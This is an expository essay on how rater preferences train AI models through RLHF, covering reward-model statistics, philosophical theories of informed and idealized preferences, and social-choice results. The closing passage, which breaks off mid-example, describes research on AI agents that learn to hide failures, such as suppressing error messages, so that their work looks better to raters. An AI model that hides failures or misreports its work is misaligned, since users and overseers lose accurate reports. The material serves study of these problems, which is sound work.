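# Raters' Immediate Judgments and Their Informed or Reflective Preferences in AI Training

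## How raters' judgments train a model, and what information or reflection could change

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers collect many of these picks, fit a second model that predicts them, and train the first model to write answers that score well with the second. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, described RLHF as the main strategy OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google used to make their language models more capable and easier to control. AI systems have since taken over part of the judging.

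Some of the raters who choose between answers are paid annotators, and others are ordinary users who see two answers side by side in a chat application and click on one. They mostly give immediate judgments, made before they have checked the facts, acted on the answer or thought it over. With more information or time, they might choose differently, so developers have to decide whether to train on the original ratings or on something closer to what the raters would say later.

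### From one choice to a trained model

Developers turned to ratings because nobody can fully define a good answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that people recognize a good answer more easily than they can define one.

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether she can enter a certain country on a passport that expires in four months. The country in fact requires six months. The chatbot can produce three answers:

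- Answer A is a flat yes: any passport still in date will do. It is confident and false.
- Answer B is hedged and true: the country seems to require six months, some nationalities may be exempt, and she should ask the consulate before she books.
- Answer C is vague: entry rules vary, and it pays to prepare early.

A rater typically sees two replies at a time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early Anthropic study, crowdworkers wrote a message to a model, read two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. They used an eight-point scale, which let them record a strong or a slight preference. But developers commonly reduce such a scale to a win or loss before training, according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook on RLHF. A slight preference then counts as much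 as a strong one. A bad answer can also win, because a rater shown a false answer and an empty one must pick one of them unless the interface allows a tie.

Next comes the reward model. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer that turns a question and an answer into one number, the score. Developers fit the scores to the raters' choices with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

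$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose that 100 raters compare A with B on the spot and 73 pick A. The fitted scores will differ by about 1, because $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73. A gap of 0 would mean an even split, and a gap of 2 would mean that about 88 raters in 100 pick A. Only the gap matters, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, so scores of 1.5 and 0.5 mean the same split as scores of 101.5 and 100.5.

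For each recorded choice, the fitting procedure adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to that choice. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, a vote for A adds 0.31 to the total and a vote for B adds 1.31. The procedure adjusts the reward model to make this total as small as it can. Each vote for A pushes the gap between the scores up and each vote for B pulls it down, and with 73 votes for A and 27 for B, these effects balance at a gap of roughly 1.

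The reward model then scores answers to questions, neither of which raters have seen, for users who never rated anything. If the passport ratings and others like them favor a confident tone, the reward model may well score confident answers highly on questions about tax or medicine too.

In the last step, developers train the chatbot to write answers with high scores, subtracting a penalty when it drifts too far from its original behavior. Halpern and colleagues show that if training reaches its exact optimum, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose the chatbot originally wrote A and B equally often, and A scores 1 point higher. With $\beta = 1$, it would write A about 2.7 times as often as B, and with $\beta = 5$, about 148 times as often. Real training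 does not reach the exact optimum, so these figures only illustrate the direction. Still, although 27 out of 100 raters preferred the true answer, a chatbot trained with a high $\beta$ on the raters' votes would almost never give it.

### Whose votes, and which rule

Developers who use the standard method to fit a reward model treat raters as interchangeable and disagreement as noise. In effect, they assume that raters all hold the same opinion and differ only through slips of attention, which would make the fitting ordinary statistical estimation. For the passport question the assumption is partly right, because there is a fact about the entry rule. But raters can also disagree about how much hedging a traveller should have to tolerate, and none of them need be mistaken. When they do, giving each answer a single score means choosing whose view prevails. Halpern and colleagues therefore treat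 reward modelling as a collective choice and analyse it with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how the preferences of many people combine into one decision.

Much of that theory concerns the rule for combining votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting methods produce three different winners from the same ballots. One of these methods is the Borda count, which under idealized conditions ranks answers exactly as Bradley-Terry fitting does.

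The choice between immediate and revised judgments concerns the ballots rather than the method of counting them. In the passport example, raters choose only between A and B, so all three of those voting methods reduce to a simple majority. A wins by 73 to 27 under each, and switching methods cannot make B, the true answer, win. But if the same 100 people had read the entry rule first, perhaps 10 would still pick A, and B would win under all three methods. To get that result, a designer (whoever decides what raters see, how long they have, which ratings count and how they are combined) has to change what goes into the voting method.

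Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that before developers choose a rule for combining raters' responses, they should find out whether those responses are preferences at all. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever was in front of them. When they removed the raters who contradicted themselves most from two datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and the average rating moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These are large changes, but it is harder to say whether the remaining ratings were better, since a rater can be consistently wrong.

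### What the same rater might say under other conditions

A rater comparing the passport answers takes perhaps half a minute to make an immediate judgment. She might well choose A, which settles the question and is good news.

If the rater read the country's published entry rule before choosing, she would express an informed preference, meaning one formed with knowledge of the relevant facts, including how things turn out. Here those facts are the six-month rule, how strictly airlines enforce it, and the consequences for a traveller of missing a flight. She would probably no longer prefer A.

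A hindsight rating is one that she gives after seeing a real or simulated outcome of acting on the answer. It often differs from an informed rating, because a single outcome includes luck and leaves out what would have happened otherwise. A traveller who trusted A and was turned away at check-in will mark it down, but if the airline's clerk overlooks the date, she arrives without trouble and gives A full marks. A traveller who follows B spends an hour on the phone to the consulate, renews her passport and flies. She never sees the trouble she avoided, and may remember B as fussy.

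She can also revise her view without learning anything new. If asked why she picked A, she may realize that she liked being reassured, and decide that she would rather have a chatbot admit doubt when a mistake could make someone miss a holiday. A preference she still stands by after thinking about it is a reflectively endorsed preference. Lambert's *Lecture 8* cites the economist Albert Hirschman, who observed in 1984 that people have preferences over their own preferences. A rater who reflects in this way is consulting them. But reflection cannot supply facts she lacks, so if she does not know the six-month rule, she can think for an hour and still stand by A.

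A revised preference is what a person actually says they prefer after more information, a delay or reflection. It is not necessarily better than the original preference. For example, a rater who picked B might change her mind after reading a fluent but mistaken defence of A.

Her idealized preference is what she would prefer with complete information and faultless reasoning. Philosophers who hold informed-desire theories explain what is good for a person in roughly these terms. In that state she might choose B, or she might reject all three answers and ask for a blunt "no, renew it first". No one will ever rate answers under those conditions, so a designer who wants to use idealized preferences has to infer them.

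A designer can collect each of the others. Asking a rater on the spot gets an immediate judgment, showing her the facts first gets an informed preference, letting her see an outcome gets a hindsight rating, and asking her again after she has thought about it gets a reflectively endorsed preference. Someone has to choose which facts count as relevant, so the informed preferences a designer collects are only as informed as the briefing. A longer briefing brings the rater closer to the ideal but never gets her there. Still, a real person gave the answer, and she can object if a designer misreports it.

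### The initial case for each

Raters' immediate judgments cost more than judgments by an AI model, but less than judgments that each require a briefing, a waiting period or a simulated outcome. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, puts the 2026 price of a single human preference at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, against less than one cent for an AI judgment. Companies keep buying human data because they regard it as a competitive advantage. At 5 dollars a comparison, a contract of 500,000 dollars (a small one, by Lambert's account) buys 100,000 comparisons. If a briefing made each one take five times as long and the price rose to match, the same money would buy 20,000. The reward model would then have to generalize to many more questions from many fewer examples.

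More information also would not help with some comparisons, such as when Lambert asks his students which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. Ghafouri and colleagues, despite their doubts, accept that raters probably hold stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other.

Immediate judgments are also what the raters actually said. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values a correction is meant to recover are real, whether the correction might throw away valuable information, and whether someone could abuse it to discard inconvenient feedback. They leave these questions open. Anyone who overrides 73 votes for answer A should explain why to those raters, even when A is false.

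The case for revised judgments starts with the raters' own aims. In Anthropic's 2022 study, Bai and colleagues instructed crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest response. They did not expect the workers to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred answers containing broken web links, which one click would have revealed. A worker trying to pick the honest answer would presumably have wanted to know that the links were broken, so a correction would serve the worker's aim as well as the designer's. Since then, developers have come to rely more on professional workforces with long written instructions. These raters may well check more, but companies publish very little about how they collect ratings.

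More ratings of the same kind would not fix this, because a bigger sample largely cancels out random errors but not shared biases. If raters all favour a confident tone or an official-looking link, more ratings only reinforce the wrong ordering in the reward model, and the training step then magnifies it. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistencies in their data did lean in particular directions. Lambert lists several known biases in preference data, including preferences for answers that are longer, open well or agree with the user.

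A later judgment isn't better just because it came later. Lambert notes that preferences drift during and after labelling. A rater who picks A on Monday may pick B on Thursday for no particular reason. In the passport case, the rater's Thursday choice is the better one to train on if she read the entry rule on Wednesday. If only time has passed, a designer who trains on Thursday's answer needs some other reason to prefer it.

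## Philosophical arguments for aggregating informed preferences

A designer who replaces a rater's immediate judgment needs a reason to think the replacement is better. Philosophers were looking for such a reason long before AI training, mostly while trying to say what makes a life go well for the person living it. Several started from the simple view that people do well when they get what they want, but counted only the wants people would have under better conditions, because people often want things by mistake. The traveller, for example, likes answer A, the flat yes, because she believes it.

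### What a person would want if she knew

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick considered a version of the informed-preference view, on which a person's good on the whole is what she would now desire if she accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to her. A traveller, for example, would have to know that the airline may turn her away and also picture herself at the check-in desk with her bags. Sidgwick added that the desires should also be in harmony with reason, and philosophers still argue about whether he accepted the simpler version without that requirement.

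John Rawls took up the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and applied it to whole plans of life. In his account, a person's good is the plan she would choose after careful reflection, knowing the relevant facts and the consequences of carrying it out. Rawls thought a rational person stops deliberating once the likely improvement is no longer worth the effort, so even by his standard a rater shouldn't look everything up. He also let the person's own tastes stand, even odd ones. He imagined someone whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepted that counting grass is this person's good. By the same reasoning, flowery prose is good for a rater who knows all the facts and still likes it.

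Richard Brandt defined a desire as rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person confronts the desire with relevant information by picturing that information repeatedly and as vividly as possible (quoted in Adler 2016, *Aggregating Moral Preferences*). Brandt barred evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and anybody's prestige from the process. This is a demanding standard for a briefing. The country's published entry rule would meet it, but a page headed "Why overconfident answers are dangerous" would not, because the heading is evaluative.

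Peter Railton imagined that an actual person, A, has a counterpart, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and reasons perfectly about means to ends. On his account, A's good is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's situation. In a 1986 article, Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk without knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

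This detail matters when collecting ratings. Suppose a designer shows a rater the passport rule and then asks which answer she prefers. Because she now knows the rule, answer B, the hedged true one, tells her nothing new, and its advice to ask the consulate looks like a waste of time. Railton's question would instead be which answer she would want to have received when she did not know the rule. An informed rater is useful as an adviser to someone uninformed, and a designer who asks only which answer she likes now may get a worse rating from her than before she learned the rule.

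These philosophers mostly wrote about one person's good at a time. *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) reprinted an essay in which the economist John Harsanyi applied the same idea to adding up many people's preferences. Harsanyi accepted a principle he called preference autonomy, which holds that the ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for someone can only be her own wants. But he thought it absurd to say that we have the same duty to help people satisfy unreasonable wants as reasonable ones. Earlier utilitarians could separate the two by an outside standard, such as whether the thing wanted would really give pleasure. Harsanyi had given up outside standards, so he needed to find one within the person.

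Harsanyi's solution was to distinguish manifest preferences from true preferences. Manifest preferences are the ones people show in their behaviour, including those that rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong passing emotion. True preferences are the ones a person would have with all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning, and a state of mind suited to rational choice. He held that social utility, the total a utilitarian tries to maximize, should be calculated from true preferences. By this standard, the 73 votes for answer A express manifest preferences, and the designer should count what those 73 people would choose if they knew the rule. Harsanyi admitted that we often lack reliable information about people's manifest preferences, and that the problem is worse for their true ones.

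### Goodin and the laundering of preferences

Harsanyi then excluded some preferences that pass his own test. Preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice can survive full information and careful reasoning, so they may be "true" in his sense. He argued that utilitarian duties rest on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards X cannot oblige me to help X hurt Y out of ill will. In his view, a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but his malicious preferences are left out when preferences are added up.

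Goodin discussed this kind of screening in "Laundering Preferences", first published in 1986 and later a chapter of *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*. He began with the problem that anyone who judges outcomes by satisfied preferences alone cannot distinguish between the satisfaction a starving man gets from a meal and the satisfaction he gets from indulging his sadism. The standard remedy is to give everyone rights that no total of satisfaction can override, but Goodin thought philosophers turned to rights too soon. Economists usually treat a preference as a bare ranking of options, but people also have reasons for their preferences and preferences about their preferences. A decision-maker who considers these may find grounds within the preferences for ignoring some of them.

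Goodin distinguished two filters a society can apply when making collective choices. An output filter removes certain options from the result, however much support they have. Rights mostly work this way. An input filter excludes certain preferences from the count. AI developers can use both. They apply an output filter if they forbid a chatbot to give bomb-making instructions, however highly the reward model scores them, and an input filter if they drop the ratings of people who reward such instructions.

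Goodin argued that an output filter cannot replace an input filter, because people's objectionable preferences still affect how they choose among the remaining options. In the passport case, suppose the designer blocks answer A because it is false. The data still reflect the raters' taste for reassurance, so C, which is vague but doesn't worry anyone, may well beat B. Goodin also objected on grounds of respect. He thought a state that counts its citizens' wish to humiliate a minority has already insulted that minority, even if a right later prevents the humiliation.

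Goodin also thought people do some of this screening themselves. He argued that each person has several preference rankings, some self-interested and some public-spirited, and expresses different ones in different settings, whereas formal models of voting assume one fixed ranking per person. Anthropologists in Thai villages found large gaps between how villagers said they would vote on public works and how they eventually voted. Community-oriented values became more important as the decision progressed. Goodin explained this partly by the role of citizen, in which some arguments are out of place, and partly by the low stakes of a single vote. One ballot almost never decides an election, so a voter has little selfish reason to cast it, but she can still get satisfaction from taking a principled stand.

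Some of this carries over to raters. One comparison among 100,000 will hardly change the chatbot a rater may use, so she has little selfish reason to favour one answer. However, she chooses alone, and usually nobody asks her to defend her choice before the people it affects. A paid rater has a private interest in finishing quickly, and an ordinary user picks whatever suits him then. So raters mostly don't face the pressures of a village meeting. A designer could restore some of them by asking raters which answer people in this situation ought to get. Goodin said that the public-spirited ranking is no truer than the private one, since the person has both.

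Adler would count only a person's self-interested preferences when measuring how well off she is, and only her impartial preferences when ranking outcomes morally. A designer therefore has to decide what the reward model should measure before deciding which preferences to exclude.

### Correcting, reconciling and excluding

Goodin gave five grounds for laundering preferences and defended them all as ways of respecting preferences. These grounds cover three different operations: correcting a mistake of fact, settling a conflict among one person's preferences, and excluding a preference as immoral. A designer who treats these as one operation will overstate her support from raters.

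The easiest corrections to defend are those of factual mistakes. A person's choice can differ from her preference because she lacks information, doesn't foresee what she will want later, reacts to how the options are framed, or wants to avoid responsibility. Disregarding the choice then serves her preference. This argument fits raters well. Anthropic told the crowdworkers in its 2022 study to pick the more helpful and honest answer, so a worker who rewards a broken link has failed at something she was trying to do. The designer can also check the correction by showing her the link.

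Correcting raters' false beliefs has limits, though. Facts cannot settle which of two poems about a goldfish is better, and some preferences are faulty without resting on a false belief. Sen and Williams point out that a person under an oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or may not think of it because of social conditioning. Similarly, a rater who has spent years with flattering chatbots could know every relevant fact and still expect flattery.

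Goodin's clearest example of a conflict within one person is a smoker who keeps trying to quit. Her smoking shows one preference and her failed attempts to quit show another, and he thought public policy should follow the attempts. But he concedes in a note that if preferences differ only in strength, there is no systematic reason to favour a weak wish to be different over a strong desire. He thought that defending the weaker wish requires an appeal to the person's image of herself, or to a distinction between what she values and what merely moves her. For AI training, this means the designer has to ask raters what they prefer on reflection. A rater who says she would rather not reward flattery has given permission to discount her earlier click for a flattering answer, but a rater who says she enjoys flattery and sees no harm in it has not.

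Goodin wanted to go further and act on preferences that people hold only by implication. He borrowed a case from Gerald Dworkin, in which a driver knows the risks of the road and still won't fasten his seat belt. Dworkin was confident that we would find an inconsistency somewhere in the man's plans and commitments. Goodin's own example is a sadist who enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog only because others recognize that a man has greater dignity. Goodin argues that this commits the sadist to a public policy that upholds human dignity. The argument is clever, but it rests on a guess about what sadists enjoy, and some may simply like causing pain. It would also be dangerous for a designer to reason this way, because if raters' denials don't count against the preferences she attributes to them, she can attribute almost anything.

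Excluding preferences as immoral needs a different kind of support. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, defends such exclusions and recounts Bernard Williams's example of a majority so prejudiced that merely knowing a small minority is present disturbs them. A utilitarian sum might favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare replied that such cases are fantasies, because no actual Nazi had desires intense enough to outweigh the suffering of his victims. Chang answers that the desires needn't be intense if the bigots sufficiently outnumber their victims. If each victim loses 1,000 units of welfare and each bigot gains one, 1,001 bigots per victim are enough. Pairwise ratings make this problem worse when developers record only wins and losses, because that leaves out intensity, and 51 bigoted raters in 100 would decide the comparison.

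Suppose a rater consistently prefers answers that demean travellers from poor countries, and she knows the entry rules and is at peace with her preference. A designer who drops her ratings does so for the travellers' sake. Goodin offered two reasons that even she might accept. The first is that people may agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if others do the same. The second, following Harsanyi, is that counting everyone's preferences rests on a sympathy that her preference conflicts with. Both are respectable reasons for excluding her ratings, but the agreement is hypothetical unless somebody asks her, and the sympathy belongs to whoever does the counting. The exclusion may well be right, but the designer shouldn't present it as what the rater would want if she were better informed.

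Goodin relied on elections to keep officials honest. Officials may override mistaken preferences if the public will eventually thank them, and voters can judge them afterwards. Raters can't vote a designer out, so the nearest substitute is to ask the same raters afterwards whether they accept the correction. This works for mistakes of fact and inner conflicts but will usually fail for exclusions.

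### Doubts about the fully informed self

All of this assumes that there is an answer to what a person would want if she knew the facts. David Velleman challenged that assumption in a 1988 article on Brandt. People can represent the same facts in words, pictures, diagrams or stories, and each may affect their desires differently. Brandt's instruction to make the facts vivid does not specify which representation to use, so it does not determine which desires would survive.

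David Sobel (1994) asked how a fully informed self could come to know all the lives she might lead. Reports aren't enough, because some experiences can only be understood by having them. If she lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones change how she experiences the later ones, so she could experience first love in only one of them. If she forgets each life before starting the next and then recovers all the memories together, it is unclear which life's standards she would use to compare them. Some lives also depend on ignorance of others. Someone who remembers many other ways of living cannot find out what it is like to be Amish and never to have known them.

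Connie Rosati (1995) argued that a person's character and history limit what she can appreciate, and that anyone able to appreciate every possible life would have changed so much that her wishes would no longer have authority for the person she was. Don Loeb (1995) raised similar doubts about whether the desires of someone so changed could show what is good for the original person.

Railton's two-person structure is a partial reply. A+ only advises A, so A+ doesn't have to share A's life or ignorance. As for why A should listen, Adler notes that people tend to be moved by the belief that someone with preferences like their own, thinking calmly and with good information, would want them to do something. That seems true, but Rosati's objection applies here, because the more A+ knows, the less reason there may be to think A+'s preferences are still like A's.

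For raters, a better reply is to require less than full information. Sobel's difficulties come from comparing whole lives, whereas a rater compares two short answers, and a handful of facts bear on the choice. She can read the entry rule without becoming someone else, and she can say afterwards whether she recognizes the new judgment as hers. Voorhoeve sets a similar condition for public measures of welfare. As far as is reasonable, each person should be able to recognize the measure as covering the things she wants, with roughly the weights she gives them.

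Velleman's objection also applies on this smaller scale. One rater might see a table of how often airlines refuse boarding, and another a photograph of a family stranded at the airport. Both briefings are accurate, but the second will probably produce harsher ratings of answer A. A designer can respond by preparing several fair briefings and relying only on verdicts that stay the same under all of them. If a verdict depends on the briefing, the raters have no informed preference for the designer to discover. This response doesn't explain why someone who grounds value in people's wants should idealize those wants at all, a question that David Enoch, Robert Sugden and Roberto Fumagalli have all raised.

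### Informed people can still disagree

If fully informed people all agreed, the choice of voting rule would be unimportant. They probably would agree on a question like whether a four-month passport is enough. Michael Smith held that claims about what people have reason to do are true only if the desires of all fully rational people would converge. Brandt was less sure of convergence, and he provided an alternative definition of moral wrongness in case fully rational people supported different moral codes. His procedure gives some grounds for this caution, because it removes desires that people would not keep after considering the facts, and two people who started with different desires may each keep theirs.

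Adler points out that anyone who defines moral facts by the preferences of several idealized advisers must either show that the advisers will agree or say what happens when they don't. He asks that the overall ranking follow the advisers when they are unanimous, treat all advisers alike, and compare any two options only by how the advisers rank those two (Independence). If there are more than two options and advisers may hold any combination of rankings, only one rule meets these conditions, which he calls the Unanimity Rule. It leaves x and y unranked if one adviser strictly prefers x to y and another strictly prefers y to x. Other rules, such as majority voting, become possible when he limits the combinations of rankings that advisers can hold, but adding a further consistency condition and one mild axiom again leaves only the Unanimity Rule.

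Reward models can't leave two answers unranked, because they give each answer a number. So developers have to relax at least one of Adler's conditions, even if every rater is perfectly informed. The Borda count, which ranks answers as Bradley-Terry fitting does under idealized conditions, violates Independence. Suppose 100 fully informed raters consider three true answers to the passport question: the hedged answer B, a blunt D ("no, renew it first"), and E, a page-long version of B. Sixty of them rank D first, then B, then E. The other forty rank B first, then E, then D. In a straight comparison D beats B by 60 to 40. The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place:

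- B gets $60 \times 1 + 40 \times 2 = 140$ points.
- D gets $60 \times 2 = 120$ points.
- E gets $40 \times 1 = 40$ points.

B now wins, even though nobody has made a mistake about passports. The result depends on whether the designer included a long-winded answer that no rater ranked first.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky carried idealization furthest in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky is interested in the sense in which Fred wants box B.

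Cases involving inner conflict are harder. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his earlier plan. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, but he notes that this conclusion takes a longer chain of inference than the diamond example did.

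Yudkowsky defined three quantities to track how far such an inference has gone. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. Muddle is how far the person contradicts himself, as when he wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. These correspond fairly well to the doubts above. Spread covers Velleman's argument that different vivid presentations lead to different wishes, and distance covers Rosati's and Loeb's fear that the informed self has become a stranger. Yudkowsky doesn't refute these objections, but he treats them as reasons for the AI to do less.

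Yudkowsky set a stricter rule for people. He wrote that in everyday life, a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because our guesses are unreliable and our urge to meddle is strong. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his answer. This rule applies to a designer who corrects ratings, since she is a person dealing with other people. It allows her to tell a rater about the six-month rule and record the rater's new choice, but not to decide that the rater would prefer blunt answers after years of studying epistemology.

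"Coherent" in the title refers to how the AI should handle disagreement among people's extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky proposed that it act where many people's wishes strongly agree and few strongly object, and leave options open elsewhere. This is not a majority vote, since a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. He also asked for less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about, so that a distant future self could veto an action more easily than demand one. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI should suspend itself or call a programmer rather than guess. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later illustrated the agreement rule by saying that the AI should stop anyone from turning people into paperclips, which nearly everyone would want, but should not interfere with pizza toppings.

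Even advocates of coherent extrapolated volition treat it as a distant goal. Arbital describes it as unsuitable for a first advanced AI, partly because phrases like "know more" are complicated and value-laden. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered his essay on the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because he had conflated a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a good place to live.

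The rule for combining wishes caused trouble here too. One suggestion was to let people's idealized representatives bargain, and to assume that if they failed to agree, a lottery would make one person dictator. In a note added in 2023, Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting the flaw. Suppose one person in 100 sincerely wants to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else the lottery is then worth

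$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01,$$

which is slightly worse than nothing. The 1% could demand nearly everything in return for not creating hell, and the others would have reason to accept. Better information doesn't help, because the malicious wishes in this case are sincere and survive extrapolation. Harsanyi would simply have excluded them.

A developer can't fully follow the advice to leave options open, because a chatbot has to write something. If informed raters split 60 to 40 between the blunt and the hedged passport answer and the developer drops the comparison, the chatbot keeps answering as it did before. It could instead ask the traveller whether she wants the short version. The asymmetry between stopping and steering is easier to apply. A developer could train against answer A on fairly modest agreement among informed raters that it is false and could leave someone stranded,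 but require much broader agreement before training every answer towards one style.

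## Formal models of what aggregation learns from uninformed or changing raters

Fitting a reward model to immediate judgments gives informed and uninformed raters some relative weight, even if developers don't intend it. Researchers have used mathematical models to work out that weight and what else goes wrong when raters see too little, misjudge the system or change their minds. Their proofs assume simplified raters, so the results apply to real raters only as far as those assumptions hold.

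### Borda count when only some raters have checked

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that influences raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. A rater's income or the instructions she followed can be hidden context. Whether she has checked the facts also fits the definition, because a standard reward model receives only the question and the answers.

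Suppose each rater picks whichever answer she values more, given her own hidden context. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who pick answer $a$ over answer $b$. The Borda count of an answer is its average share against all the answers on offer:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers by Borda count even when raters differ in ways that aren't in the reward model's input. With three answers, the Borda count gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place.

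In the passport example, suppose that 70 of 100 raters have not checked the entry rule. They rank the flat yes (A) first, the hedged truth (B) second and the vague answer (C) last. The 30 who have checked rank B first, then C, then A, because they prefer an empty answer to a false one. The table shows what happens as more raters check the rule.

| Raters who have checked | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Votes for A against B |
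|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 140 | 130 | 30 | 70 to 30 |
| 34 | 132 | 134 | 34 | 66 to 34 |
| 51 | 98 | 151 | 51 | 49 to 51 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 | 100 | 0 to 100 |

Each rater who checks takes two points from A and gives one to B, so four more raters are enough to erase A's 10-point lead. In a straight vote between A and B, A leads by 40 votes and each rater who checks narrows the gap by two, so the result changes only when 21 more check.

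As with the long-winded answer E earlier, the difference comes from an answer that nobody ranks first, here C. Raters who have checked rank A below both B and C, so A loses points to each. But C can also make it harder for the true answer to win. Suppose that raters who have checked prefer a wrong answer to no answer and rank B, A, C, while those who haven't checked dislike hedging most and rank A, C, B. Then B doesn't take the lead until 67 raters have checked. So the true answer may need about a third of the raters to be informed, or about two thirds, depending on where they rank C.

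Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head, as it did with the blunt answer D. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the method's known weaknesses. In the table, with 34 informed raters, Borda count passes over A in this way, which happens to favor the correct answer. Under the other pair of rankings, with 60 informed raters, B beats both A and C by 60 to 40, but A still gets a higher Borda score than B, 140 points to 120.

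The proof shows how this happens. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rates against its opponents add up to the same total as its actual win rates. With 30 informed raters, A won 70% of the time against B and 70% against C, so its predicted win rates must add up to 1.4. Solving for all three answers puts A's score about 0.16 above B's and 1.8 above C's. These scores predict that A beats B 54% of the time and C 86% of the time. Both predictions are wrong even though their total is correct, because no set of three scores can reproduce all three actual win rates.

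The theorem assumes that developers compare every pair of answers equally often, collect unlimited ratings and fit a reward model that can give any answer any score. In practice they meet none of these conditions exactly. *Open Problems* also cites Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot has a vast space of possible answers and changes while developers collect the data. The thresholds of 34 and 67 therefore show how sensitive the outcome can be, but not how many informed raters a real dataset needs. The theorem also does not distinguish knowledge from taste, so a rater who has read the entry rule counts as much as one who dislikes long sentences.

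Comparisons also leave out how much is at stake for each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students, so training on their choices removes the information. Reading about the grants barely bothered these users, but the information mattered a great deal to the poorer minority. If users could report the value of each answer as a number, averaging the numbers would keep the information in. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only which answer won can always recover the order of those averages, even from unlimited data. A designer who wants to weigh an hour on the phone to the consulate against a missed holiday therefore needs data other than comparisons.

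As a partial remedy, they train reward models that give each answer a range of scores. A wide range suggests that raters disagree for a reason missing from the data. They tested this on Anthropic's 2022 dataset, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and left out the labels showing which was which. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and only 53% on the two combined, so the method detected that something was missing. In another version, they scored each answer by the low end of its range. A standard reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving), compared with 13.4% for this one. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%.

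In the passport example, the low end of the range would favour B, because 30 raters put A last and nobody puts B last. But the same method would mark down a true answer that uninformed raters hated, because a wide range indicates that raters disagree but not which of them had checked.

### Raters who see only part of what the system did

Even careful raters can't check the parts of an AI's work that they can't see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. It grows as AI systems browse the web and run software in the background while the user sees only the result.

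In one model, a rater sees an observation of the system's work, such as a log file, and considers what might have happened. She rates the observation by the average value of those possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If developers treat her ratings as though she had seen everything, they train the system to maximize how good its work looks to her.

Their main example is an AI agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. When an installation fails silently, the log is blank, and the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Some invented numbers show how the incentive arises. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, no attempt 0, a failure with an error message −2, and a hidden failure −6, because the user discovers it later at a bad moment. Installations succeed half the time. The rater thinks there is a 10% chance that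 a blank log conceals a failure, so she values a blank log at −0.6, which is better than the −2 she gives an honest error message. The two ways of working compare as follows:

- An agent that reports errors is worth $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 2$, and that is also how it looks.
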